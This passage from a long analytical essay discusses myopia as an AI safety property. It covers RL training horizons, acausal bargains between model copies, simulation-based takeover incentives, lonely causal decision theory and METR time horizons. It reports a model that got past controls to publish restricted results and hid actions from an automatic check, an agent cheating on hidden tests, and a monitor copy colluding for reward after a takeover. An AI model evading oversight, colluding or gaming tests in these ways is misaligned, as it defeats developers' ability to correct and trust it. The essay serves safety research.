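That protection weakens when developers train a model to play the same character, usually a helpful assistant, in every conversation. If the assistant has long-term aims, they will be present in all of those conversations. The essay treats a trustworthy predictor as only half of a solution, because people would still need a reliable way to make it play trustworthy characters.

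### From single tokens to whole answers

Developers have since moved away from pure next-token prediction because other methods work better. One such method is *multi-token prediction*, which trains a model to predict the next several tokens at each position. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle et al., Meta, 2024) reported that a 13-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 12% more problems on one programming benchmark and 17% more on another than a comparable next-token model.

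Multi-token prediction takes training further from value myopia, because it scores the computation at each position directly on later tokens. It leaves consequence-blindness intact, since all the tokens come from existing text. It may also change a model's planning less than its name suggests. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much models' internal computation revealed about later tokens before they chose the next one. It revealed mainly the next few tokens on text generated from an artificial grammar, but a good deal about distant tokens on a path-finding task, whether the models were trained with next-token or multi-token prediction. Even the models trained to predict only the next token planned further ahead when the task required it.

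Reinforcement learning on whole answers is a larger change. The model writes an answer, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A person or a program then scores the result, and training reinforces the tokens that led to a high score. Training now rewards the model for how its tokens affect what comes later, at least until the end of the answer.

Oesterheld's example shows the difference. Suppose the trainers pass the first component's answer to the second and reward both for their combined accuracy. Writing 55.0000000000034 now barely reduces the first component's accuracy and allows the second to get 89. If the first component tries this, and the second has learned to use the extra digits, training will reinforce the behavior.

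After OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning on its own written reasoning, a reader of the essay commented that o1's next-token predictions were "definitely not consequence blind". Most of what such a model writes before its final answer is useful only because it helps the model write what comes later.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this kind of training may also strengthen planning. In pretraining, if a model fails to anticipate "accountant" and predicts "a", the text still supplies the correct "an". Planning helps more when the model has to continue from its own mistake. They did not test this hypothesis. A commenter on Murphy and Kinniment's post expected a more modest effect, at least at first, because a pretrained model already computes a good deal about where a sentence is going, and reinforcement learning may just use that in whatever way raises the reward fastest.

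Losing consequence-blindness does not give a model an unlimited horizon, because the incentive still stops at the end of the episode. But episodes can be long, since developers also apply reinforcement learning to agentic tasks that take far longer than writing an answer.

### Early tests of myopia

In 2022, Murphy and Kinniment tried to detect whether training on whole answers made language models less myopic. They asked models to choose at random between option A, a string of abuse and conspiracy theories, and option B, a polite offer of help. They recorded only the probability of each letter. The letter A is harmless in itself, so they reasoned that a model which avoided it must be anticipating the abuse that would follow.

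Across 1,088 prompts, the original GPT-3 models showed almost no preference between the letters. Three of the four InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, clearly disfavored the toxic option. This preference nearly disappeared when both options were toxic or both were helpful.

Murphy and Kinniment later realised that a model could do this without looking beyond the next token, by learning to avoid a letter that appears beside abuse in the prompt. They also found that OpenAI had trained most of the models to imitate human demonstrations and top-rated model answers, not with reinforcement learning as they had thought. This weakened their reason for expecting the models to look ahead.

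Murphy and Kinniment planned a second experiment to compare prompts where the letter alone was a complete answer with prompts that required the model to repeat the whole option. A model that looked ahead should avoid the toxic option more strongly when it would have to repeat it. A commenter pointed out that a plain next-token predictor would also avoid the toxic option's letter if the prompt described an assistant that never says anything offensive, because such an assistant would be unlikely to choose that option. That predictor would still be myopic under Murphy and Kinniment's definition. Murphy replied that the test was informative only when the prompt contained no such description.

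That reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because further training can have the same effect as the description. It can teach a model that the speaker is an inoffensive assistant, and the model may then avoid the letter simply because such a speaker would avoid it. The commenter also doubted that this type of myopia was one of the five most important risk factors for deceptive alignment.

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues used language models to write large sets of multiple-choice questions, some of which offered a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. They treated a preference for the larger, later reward as a sign that a model was not myopic.

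Perez and colleagues tested a model's answers to questions about waiting, whereas Murphy and Kinniment tested whether a model would accept a worse score on one token for a better score on later ones. As with the questions about sums of money, the answers may only reflect the model's prediction of how a sensible assistant would reply. A consequence-blind predictor could choose the later reward every time and look far-sighted on these questions, even if its training had blocked every gradient from later tokens.

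## Short-sighted agents that reason about copies, predecessors and successors

Unlike a consequence-blind predictor, a value-myopic agent considers the effects of its output, and clever reasoning can lead it to act for the benefit of a future it doesn't care about. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with an agent that faces a button in every episode and cares only about its reward in that episode. Pressing the button gives the agent +1 now and the next episode's agent −10.

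Xu and Hubinger liken the button to the marshmallow test, which offers a child one sweet now or two later. Refraining stands for deception, which also gives up something now for a larger gain later. They therefore want an agent that presses every time, even though a series of agents that all press does much worse than a series that all refrain.

### A bargain with one's predecessor

The agent's reward depends on its own choice and on what its predecessor did:

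| | Predecessor pressed | Predecessor refrained |
|---|---|---|
| Agent presses | −9 | 1 |
| Agent refrains | −10 | 0 |

An agent that follows *causal decision theory* rates each action by what it would cause. It can't change what its predecessor chose in the last episode, and pressing is worth 1 more whatever that choice was, so it presses.

Now suppose the agent believes that its predecessor had the same design and faced the same question. Whatever it decides, its predecessor will have decided too. That leaves two possible outcomes, −9 if both press and 0 if both refrain, so refraining looks better by 9. Philosophers call this superrational reasoning. The agents in effect keep a bargain ("I refrain if and only if my predecessor did") without exchanging a word. Such bargains are *acausal*, because they rest on what each party can infer about the other and not on any communication. (In two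 places Xu and Hubinger wrote "press" where their argument needs "not press", probably because they reversed the set-up while drafting.)

The match doesn't have to be exact. If the agent thinks its predecessor made the same choice with probability p, it expects 1 − 10p from pressing and −10(1 − p) from refraining, so it refrains when p exceeds 55%.

It matters whether the agents know their place in the series. The first agent has no predecessor and gains 1 by pressing. If the second knows that it is second, it can work out that the first was in a different position and pressed, so it has no reason to refrain either. The same reasoning then applies to the third, and the bargain can fail in this way for every agent in the series.

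Agents in the button game play for points, but it is less clear what a real model would bargain for. Xu and Hubinger suggest it might bargain for its continued existence, since training may greatly alter a model that fails to deceive. They also suggest deployment, which is unlikely for any one version of a model but which that version might value enormously.

Intelligence alone doesn't produce this failure, because a causal reasoner presses however intelligent it is. An agent refrains only if it treats its own choice as evidence about its predecessor's choice, or as a kind of control over it. Such an agent needs only enough intelligence to realise that it has predecessors and that they think as it does.

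When developers use one copy of a model to monitor another, Redwood Research expects a monitor that wants reward on its own episode to report the other copy's misbehaviour, because silence would risk its reward and bring it nothing. Redwood adds that copies of a reward-seeker generally don't share a goal, since each cares about its own reward. But a capable copy might persuade the monitor that it will reward the monitor's silence after taking over. Because the reward would result from that silence, even a causal reasoner could accept the offer, provided the reward arrived within the period it cares about.

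### Not knowing which agent one is

A short-sighted agent can also refrain from pressing because it doesn't know which step it is at. Suppose a press still gives +1 but now gives −10 to every agent after step 1,000. An agent that puts probability q on being past that step expects 1 − 10q from pressing, so it refrains if q is above 10%. On the most natural reading of the rule, an agent that presses after step 1,000 penalises itself, so an agent using causal decision theory would refrain at the same threshold. If a press harmed only later agents, the agent would again refrain only if it assumed that earlier agents had chosen as it does.

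Xu and Hubinger's other example is a prisoner's dilemma between two myopic players, Alice and Bob. Half the time, the game swaps their actions and rewards Alice as if she had done what Bob tried to do, and vice versa. Alice's payoff without a swap, and her average payoff with this rule, are:

| Alice tries to | Bob tries to | No swapping | Swapped half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 1 | 1 |
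| Cooperate | Defect | −1 | 1/2 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 2 | 1/2 |
| Defect | Defect | −1 | −1 |

Without swapping, defecting is only weakly dominant, because it gains Alice a point if Bob cooperates, but if he defects she gets −1 either way. With swapping, cooperating is strictly better whatever Bob does. In a standard prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection would be worth more than −1. If it were worth 0, cooperating would still be better with swapping, and Alice should cooperate whenever the chance of a swap exceeds one in three.

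Xu and Hubinger compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which selfish people choose fair rules because they don't know what position in society they will occupy. Similarly, a model that can't tell whether it is in training or deployment may behave well in both, because misbehaving would have bad consequences for it if it were in training.

Simulations are a more exotic source of uncertainty. Redwood Research cites a possibility that Carlsmith raised, in which a myopic AI comes to believe that a future AI has already taken over and is simulating it to reward it for helping with the takeover. The reward would arrive within the current episode, so it could sway even an agent that is indifferent to the future. If the agent would lose 1 point by helping in the real world and gain 1,000 by helping in such a simulation, helping has the higher expected reward if the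 agent sees just over a 0.1% chance that it is in one.

A cap on reward raises that threshold. Suppose reward runs from 0 to 1. The agent can earn 0.9 by doing its job if it is in the real world, or 1 by helping with the takeover if it is in the simulation, and the wrong choice earns nothing in either case. It will help with the takeover only if it thinks the simulation is more than about 47% likely. Xu and Hubinger suggest that planning with only the most probable world-model, as BoMAI does, might avoid the problem altogether. A commenter pointed out that this works only while the agent finds the simulation unlikely. If the simulation became its most probable model, the agent would act as though it were certain to be in the simulation.

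None of these failures requires a special decision theory. An agent becomes vulnerable when it can consider such possibilities and assigns them enough probability. Greater intelligence makes at least the first condition more likely.

### Paying to have existed

In the counterfactual mugging puzzle, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Paying gets you nothing once you have seen tails, yet people who would pay gain $4,950 on average over both outcomes.

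Xu and Hubinger's version has two buttons. STOP ends the environment and gives the agent +1. DEFERENCE gives the agent -1 and the previous episode's agent +10. An agent that already exists may have reason to defer, even though STOP gives it more reward in its own episode. Its predecessor may have simulated it to decide whether to let it exist, and would have preferred a successor that defers. The agent may even be that simulation. If it defers and its own successor does too, its total reward is 9.

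The predecessor would not need a simulation if it could work out what its successor would do. In practice, a deployed model might reason about whether it would exist if it did not respect the aims of earlier versions, and then give those aims some weight, especially if it had to give up little to do so.

A causal reasoner that is sure it is real will stop deferring, because that can't change what its predecessor has already decided. A causal reasoner that suspects it is being simulated might defer without any unusual decision theory, if it cares whether the real version comes to exist.

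### A deliberately dumb decision theory

Xu and Hubinger think most of these problems arise because the agent is "too smart". They have in mind agents that use updateless or functional decision theory. Such an agent picks the decision rule that does best overall, counting every case where something predicts or copies its decision. It accepts acausal bargains and pays counterfactual muggers. Xu and Hubinger propose looking for a "dumb decision theory" instead, and list five things it should do.

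In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it foresaw that the player would leave behind an open box containing $1,000. A dumb agent always takes both boxes. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues a traveller stranded in the desert only if he can tell that the traveller will pay him once they reach town. A dumb agent wouldn't pay, so the driver leaves it there.

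The middle column below gives Xu and Hubinger's view of causal decision theory. The last gives the view of a later commenter on their post, who considered agents that seek reward and don't try to protect their goals from training:

| A dumb agent should | Does causal decision theory ensure this? | Does policy-gradient training favour it? |
|---|---|---|
| Defect against copies of itself and take both boxes | Yes | Yes |
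| Pretend to accept acausal bargains, then cheat | Yes | Yes, judging by Parfit's hitchhiker |
| Never wonder which agent it is | Perhaps | Weakly or not at all |
| Refuse counterfactual muggings | Yes | Yes |
| Never become, or create, an agent that breaks these rules | No | Hard to guarantee |

The commenter's favourable answers assume that training includes the relevant situations. In the button game, for example, pressing earns 1 more than refraining whatever the predecessor chose, so gradient training will normally strengthen pressing. This matches how plain gradient learning behaved in Krueger and colleagues' test. But training has little effect on an agent's beliefs about simulators, because an agent that hopes to please a simulator may do exactly what training rewards.

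The claim about copies has some experimental support. After reinforcement learning on prisoner's dilemmas, Kimi K2.6 became much more likely to call cooperation with a copy irrational. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar tendency in earlier work, where small neural networks trained together on social dilemmas learned greedy strategies that left them worse off. Researchers in that field regard this as a fault, and one of their remedies is LOLA, an algorithm that accounts for how agents' choices affect what other agents learn. In simple repeated dilemmas, it can learn tit-for-tat, which means copying the other player's last move. Developers who want their agents to work well together have good reason to use such methods, and may train away the defection that a dumb decision theory requires.

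Causal decision theory fails the last requirement because other kinds of agent do better in many situations that involve prediction. A causal reasoner that expects to face such situations will rewrite itself to do better in them. But this argument assumes that it cares about those situations. A value-myopic agent at the button can't change its predecessor's choice by rewriting itself, and it doesn't value how well its rewritten self does in the next episode. Rewriting itself would help only if that affected something else before the cut-off. The later commenter was still worried about agents that reason at length, because long-term values seemed likely to prevail in them.

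Another commenter felt a "sense of doom" about relying on AI systems that are dumb in some ways but surpass people in others. The reply was that such an agent need not be stupid by its own standards, since it would see agents that bargain acausally as giving up utility for nothing. It would still do worse than they do on the problems these agents actually face.

The same critic doubted that developers could meet the requirement about identity. An agent that is certain who it is might still be certain that it is in a simulation, so it would also have to believe, roughly, that humans created it and that no other intelligence had arranged for those humans to exist. Nobody knows how to shape a model's beliefs that precisely, and the critic thought producing a dumb agent would be about as hard as producing an aligned one.

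### Lonely causal decision theory

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger, August 2021) proposed a specific decision rule. Shimi and Hubinger had first judged candidate rules on puzzles like Newcomb's, but this didn't make clear how much ability an agent would lose by giving up deception, so they turned to small problems modelled on the ways people might train and use AI.

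The proposed *lonely causal decision theory* adds one step to causal decision theory. The agent starts with a diagram of what causes what. It traces every path from its current choice to another agent's decision or one of its own later decisions, and cuts the last link in each path. It then picks the action with the best consequences in the remaining diagram. If another decision really depends on the agent's choice, the agent works out that decision from a fixed guess about what it was going to choose.

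Suppose the stamp collector wants as many blue stamps as possible today and tomorrow, and an inspector checks today's purchases. The lonely collector's diagram looks like this, with × marking the cut:

```
purchases today ------------> blue stamps today
purchases today -----×------> inspector's decision ---> blue stamps tomorrow
```

If the collector buys only blue stamps, it gets 10 today. The inspector notices and retrains it, and it gets 4 tomorrow. If it hides its preference by buying every colour, it gets 4 blue stamps today, escapes retraining and gets 50 tomorrow. A lonely collector whose fixed guess implies a 50% chance of retraining expects 27 tomorrow whatever it does today:

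| | Causal decision theory | Lonely causal decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| Buys only blue stamps | 10 + 4 = 14 | 10 + 27 = 37 |
| Buys every colour | 4 + 50 = 54 | 4 + 27 = 31 |

The lonely collector reveals the preference that the ordinary collector hides. The fixed guess adds the same amount to both options, so buying blue is still ahead by 6.

This collector wants tomorrow's stamps, so it is not value-myopic, and it can think about tomorrow in detail. It is selectively consequence-blind, ignoring any effect that its action would have through someone's decision. When a reader objected that "myopia" was a misleading name for this, "selective myopia" or "agent myopia" was suggested in reply. The blindness applies only at the moment of choice, so the collector can learn that inspectors react to what they see, but it doesn't use that knowledge when it acts.

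One of Shimi and Hubinger's problems concerns an agent that can't tell training from deployment. If it defects in training, it gets 1 and the process stops. If it cooperates, it moves on towards deployment, where defecting is worth 4 and cooperating to the end is worth nothing. With one step of each kind, an agent that defects with probability d expects

d + 4d(1 − d)

which is highest when d is 5/8. (Shimi and Hubinger give 1/3, which is the solution to the older puzzle they adapted, with different payoffs.) On either figure, an ordinary agent will sometimes behave well in training and defect in deployment. A lonely agent believes that its choice in training has no effect, because an overseer's decision comes in between, so it considers only deployment and always defects. Developers then see it defect in training.

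The protection disappears if the agent ignores only part of its influence on other decisions. Shimi and Hubinger considered variants that ignore this influence only after it has passed through N other decisions. Even when N is 1, the agent deceives and usually modifies itself when it can.

### What counts as an agent

This protection depends on the decisions in the diagram being labelled correctly. If the collector models the inspector as a set of nerve cells, none of which makes decisions, it cuts no links and is free to deceive him. One commenter imagined an AI that was sure it could never influence an agent but had found some useful inputs to "deterministic biological neural nets". As an AI gets better at modelling people in detail, it will have more descriptions like this available, so this failure does get worse with intelligence.

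Shimi and Hubinger replied that the AI should know when it is splitting an agent into parts, and still believe that it can't influence the whole. They hoped that language models would learn the concept of an agent from human writing. Training an AI to copy how people apply the concept might even err on the side of safety, because people tend to treat too many things as agents. Neither idea has yet been developed into a method.

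Even with correct labels, an agent can get round the cuts. Joe Collman, a frequent critic of the proposal in the comments, imagined an AI that foresees which of two buttons a person will press and swaps their wiring. This changes what the decision achieves without influencing the decision itself. Collman accepted that the AI would have no reason to hide the tampering, so developers could often catch it in training. But if they kept correcting the tampering they noticed, only the kinds they missed would remain. The reply was that the theory is only meant to make an agent reveal such behaviour in training, and that what to do after catching it is a more general, unsolved problem.

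Uncertainty about position also affects a lonely agent despite the cuts. In the version of the button game with a penalty after step 1,000, an agent that presses too late incurs the penalty without any other agent making a decision, so a lonely agent refrains from pressing at the same 10% threshold as an ordinary one. A commenter described a bad actor who runs 1,000 simulated copies of the lonely agent and uses a simple program to reward them for the action he wants. The link to the reward stays in place because the program isn't an agent.

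### Acting among people

A lonely agent won't ask anyone to open a door, because it thinks the request will make no difference. For the same reason, it is indifferent to a reward that a person decides after seeing what it did. This makes it a poor match for MONA with a human overseer, because it would see no point in earning her approval. It would respond only to approval calculated by a program that it did not regard as an agent.

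The agent can also end up with contradictory beliefs. In Collman's example, it stands next to a man flying a kite and can burn the kite. Before acting, it gives equal probabilities to the man moving the kite left, moving it right and waving his arms in anger. If it can't affect his decision, it must keep the same probabilities after burning the kite, and so believe both that the kite is gone and that he will probably go on flying it. Hubinger was willing to accept this because the contradiction arises only at the moment of choice and doesn't interfere with learning.

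Collman's more practical worry was that an agent that ignores effects running through other people's decisions, or its own future ones, would accept enormous damage through those decisions for a tiny gain elsewhere. For example, it might delete itself to free some disk space. Hubinger replied that the theory was meant only to produce an agent that is never deceptive, not to make it fully aligned, and that an agent that was going to delete itself would do so in training, where its developers could correct it. Collman agreed that the theory seemed to prevent deception but doubted that developers would find many goals for which such an agent behaved acceptably.

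### Plans over several steps

A lonely agent can still make long-term plans even when the links to its own later decisions are cut. Suppose the collector can spend 2 stamps today to set up a printing press that will produce 20 tomorrow if it switches the press on. It can't influence tomorrow's decision, but it can guess it. If it thinks it will switch the press on with probability s, it expects to gain 20s − 2 stamps, so it sets up the press if s is above 10%. Shimi and Hubinger describe the same possibility with a paperclip factory.

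The fixed guess made no difference in the inspector example, but here it determines how far ahead the agent plans. If the agent always assumes that it will do nothing after the present step, it will never start a plan that needs more than one step. A commenter pointed out that this would also prevent it from gathering information or thinking a problem through, which take several steps too. If it assumes that it will go on making sensible decisions, it will again plan for the long term wherever no other agent's decision intervenes. The reply conceded that it was an open question where the guess should come from.

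### Imitating people who influence one another

Shimi and Hubinger mainly propose using a lonely agent as a simulator that predicts what some person or group would do and outputs that prediction. They most want it to simulate HCH, in which simulated copies of a human consult one another. Lonely causal decision theory suits this task because it cuts only the links that start from the agent's own choice, so the agent can still predict how the copies affect each other's answers. They rejected a variant that cut the links between all agents, because every copy in HCH would then seem to ignore the rest.

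An ordinary causal reasoner that can modify itself may cheat at this task by changing its internal model of HCH to one that always gives the same answer and is therefore easy to match. The lonely agent sees no benefit in that, because it thinks it can't affect the people in its model.

But the same belief may prevent it from simulating them well. Collman argued that an accurate simulation of a person behaves like a person, so the agent should label the simulation as an agent too. It would then assume that adjusting the rest of the simulation has no effect on that part, and would misjudge which adjustments improve its predictions. Hubinger called this "a real concern". He suggested that the agent might find a way to predict people without running anything agent-like inside itself, which would probably be safer, but granted that doing this efficiently might be impossible.

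### Building a far-sighted helper

A short-sighted agent may also create something that isn't short-sighted. Suppose the collector can either buy 20 stamps this afternoon or write a trading program that will have bought 30 by the evening count. The program's goal is to collect stamps indefinitely, and it works hard today because good results will keep it running. A collector that cares only about tonight's count will write the program, because it doesn't care whether the program survives until tomorrow. This requires skill but no unusual decision theory, so the danger increases with the collector's ability.

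A lonely collector won't write the program to get those 30 stamps if it labels the program an agent, because it will assume that its own work can't affect what the program buys. If it labels the program a tool, it doesn't make this assumption, so it writes the program. Even a correct label won't stop it if the reward comes from something else, such as an automatic check that, before the program has decided anything, rewards the collector for delivering the code.

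Hubinger argued that a lonely agent shouldn't stop using this decision theory once it has started, because it never believes that rewriting itself will achieve anything. This argument covers deliberate changes, but Collman pointed out that an agent that doesn't aim to create other agents may still create them as a side effect of pursuing something else. He thought an agent couldn't reliably avoid creating other agents if it was completely indifferent to influencing them. He suggested a looser rule that would let an agent consider its influence on certain other lonely agents, but he expected that it wouldn't work.

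Developers could instead penalise an agent as soon as it builds a far-sighted helper. An overseer who gives non-myopic approval could lower the collector's score for writing the trading program, if she can tell from the code that the program's plans extend beyond tonight.

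## Agents built for long tasks

A developer who penalises a collector for building far-sighted helpers has to weigh that against customers' growing demand for agents that can take over long projects. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives an idea of how strong this demand is. The company asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

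### What a task time horizon measures

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how long a task agents can complete. Its staff time skilled people on tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time people needed. The agent's *task time horizon* is the task length, measured in human time, at which that chance is 50%, or another chosen rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

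In January, METR (2026) estimated a 50% horizon of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. In March it corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May it estimated a horizon of 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. METR added much longer tasks for a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information and gives a horizon of about a working week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

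The trend is more reliable than the individual estimates. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how METR treats human completion times, and the doubling time changed by at most 10%. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly each time task length is multiplied by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

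Horizons on real work also look much shorter. In October 2026 agents at OpenAI completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in practice. METR's original tasks are self-contained and a program can check the result, whereas most jobs require background knowledge and judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations for the November update, and its staff considered none of those evaluations useful.

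Whichever of these figures is right, finishing a long task doesn't show that an agent cares about what happens afterwards. The stamp collector might fill an album that would take a person a month, yet be indifferent to the album once the customer has it. A collector that wants stamps for ever may be too clumsy to finish an hour's work. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of tools. An agent with those strengths might get through days of debugging by repairing whatever fails next, which takes a good memory of what it has already tried but not much foresight. A long task horizon is therefore some evidence against cognitive myopia and almost none against value myopia. METR (2026) stated that its tests of Claude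 Opus 5.5 on difficult long tasks did not assess the model's alignment.

### How developers train agents for long work

Developers usually start with a language model that has learned to predict text, then apply reinforcement learning to whole attempts at a task. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a widely used method in its report on its R1 model (2025). The model attempts the same problem several times, a program scores each attempt, and training gives every token in an attempt the same credit:

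A = (r − m) / s

where r is the score of that attempt, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group. If one of four attempts succeeds and scores 1 while the others score 0, every token of the successful attempt gets a credit of 1.73 and every token of the others gets −0.58. The first token gets as much as the last, however long the attempt was, so the discount factor within an attempt is in effect 1.

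Like reinforcement learning on whole answers, this training is not myopic over the length of the task, and it works against consequence-blindness. It does not change value myopia about what happens after the task, because nothing that happens after the score affects the credit.

Some developers do discount later rewards. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, trained its Kimi-Researcher agent (2025) with a discount factor γ below 1 on successful attempts, so that early actions receive more reward if success follows sooner. With γ at 0.95, for example, the first action of a successful 20-step search receives a reward of 0.38, and the first action of a successful 50-step search receives 0.08. Moonshot wanted quicker searches, and its discount still rewards the agent for reaching the end.

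Longer tasks also mean longer episodes. Rohin Shah said in a June 2026 interview that developers were running reinforcement learning over a week at most, and that he expected this to produce models that grab short-term reward rather than models with ambitious long-term goals. That is reassuring about goals that last for years. But over a week, a value-myopic agent can still benefit from acquiring resources on the first day, and it would lose nearly everything it was working for if someone switched it off that evening.

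An agent on a long task also needs to remember what it has done. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. This limits its memory of past work, which also hinders long plans, because an agent that has forgotten why it started something is unlikely to finish it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, to condense its history whenever the window fills up and then continue. OpenAI reported seeing it work on single tasks for more than 24 hours.

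*MemAgent* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows how training can reinforce this kind of note-taking. The model reads a long document in pieces, rewrites a short set of notes after each one, and answers a question at the end. Training uses the answer's score to reinforce the notes from every stage. Since the notes are useful only at later stages, this rewards the model for helping its future self. By Redwood Research's definition, all the stages together are one episode, although the model never sees them in one transcript.

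If trainers score each task separately, an agent that keeps notes from one task to the next can use them to influence later tasks but isn't rewarded for doing so. The notes are still one way its goals might drift after deployment.

Demand for agents that do long tasks may not always push training away from myopia. If an episode takes a week, a six-month training run has time for only about 26 episodes one after another, and it is hard to tell from a single score at the end which of thousands of actions helped. Developers therefore have a practical reason to reward intermediate steps. This makes training myopic only if each reward reinforces just the step it was given for, as in MONA, but the agent then doesn't learn strategies whose value the overseer doesn't recognize.

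Agents already carry out multi-step hacks. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. The model's estimated time horizon depended so heavily on how METR counted this cheating that METR could not settle on a figure. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. This hack takes at least two steps, and the model benefits from it entirely within the task.

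### What went wrong in OpenAI's long runs

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case its instructions were to share its results only inside the company, but it got past the controls meant to enforce this and published them, following the rules of the public contest it was working on. In another it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and disguised its actions so that an automatic check would miss them.

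OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these incidents. It also added a monitor that follows a whole run and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged what they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

OpenAI attributes the model's unwanted actions to its persistence in pursuing the goal a user had given it, and says a long run gave it more chances to take such actions. OpenAI doesn't suggest that the model had aims beyond the task. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as runs went on, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer.

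That explanation fits the incidents, and in the second case the model told the user that it was getting round the check, which would be odd if it were hiding a long-term plan. But OpenAI reports no experiment that would rule out longer-term aims. If OpenAI is right, that is a bigger problem for the safety case for myopia than long-term aims would be, because an agent that cares about nothing after its task ends can still have reasons to evade oversight during the task, and developers are making tasks longer.

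OpenAI also found that each step an agent takes can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. An overseer using MONA, which judges one step at a time, could approve every step of such a sequence. A monitor that sees the whole run, as in OpenAI's remedy, is more likely to notice the problem. But if developers also used the monitor's verdict as a reward, they would bring back the weakness of Ngo's "semi-myopia".

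### Can a short-sighted solver handle a far-sighted problem?

All these agents gave up some myopia to become useful over long tasks. In November 2021, Evan Hubinger and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, disagreed about whether this is necessary. Their example was designing a microscopic machine that would have to work correctly over hours and days.

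Hubinger thought a myopic system could produce such a design by imitating HCH. It would have to reason at length about how the machine would behave, but only to match HCH's answer. He expected such a system to have no reason to deceive anyone, and said this was the only sense of myopia that mattered. In support, he cited a proof by Alexander Turner that the general tendency towards power-seeking disappears if goals concern an agent's own actions and observations instead of the state of the world. The proof covers such goals as a class, so a particular goal, such as imitating someone who seeks power, can still lead to power-seeking.

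Yudkowsky replied that in this story the work itself is far-sighted. A computer can plan even though its transistors also contain no models of the future. If the finished design has carefully chosen effects days later, something in the system must have reasoned about those effects, and he thought whatever did that reasoning would be dangerous wherever it was. Another participant called this a kind of conservation law, and Yudkowsky agreed.

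A commenter who sided with Yudkowsky argued that an accurate imitation of HCH will deceive people in any situation where HCH would, and that an imitation too rough to reproduce the deception has probably also lost the planning ability that made HCH worth imitating. On this view, deception and useful planning come from the same kind of reasoning. Separating them would require a filter with a model of what people want, and building one is the problem alignment researchers started with.

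Hubinger accepted the first half and answered that developers should imitate something that wouldn't deceive them. The imitation would still be useful because they can't run HCH itself, which would need far too many simulated people. He also agreed that imitating HCH was probably not enough for the hardest problems. He suggested stronger goals that he thought a myopic system could still pursue safely, such as finding the hypothesis that best combines HCH's prior judgement with the evidence. The commenter thought this only moved the problem back a step, like adding gears to a perpetual motion machine.

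Part of the disagreement was about accuracy. One participant imagined copying a trustworthy man called Bob and running the copy for a million subjective years. Yudkowsky thought nobody would have an accurate enough copy until it was far too late, and that imperfect copies doing huge amounts of work would be lethal. Hubinger agreed that a model which merely behaves like Bob offers no guarantee. He wanted a model whose goal really is to imitate, and thought such models were simple enough for training to find. Others doubted this. In a related exchange, one critic argued that an agent able to think about long-term matters will usually care about them, because nobody knows how to separate the thinking from the caring. The reply was that many clever people are short-sighted.

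Both sides agree that the far-sighted reasoning has to happen somewhere. Hubinger's proposal leaves it to HCH, the system being imitated. This helps if people can trust HCH more than an agent trained on results, and if training can produce a faithful imitator. Myopia doesn't guarantee either condition. Since 2021, developers who wanted long tasks done have mostly taken models that began as imitators and added reinforcement learning on outcomes. This is evidence that pure imitation isn't competitive, at least when the model imitates the ordinary people who wrote its training text, but it doesn't show that a myopic solver is impossible. Blocking gradients between tokens seems to hurt performance more as models grow, which also suggests that keeping a capable model short-sighted makes it perform worse.

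### Dividing the work into bounded services

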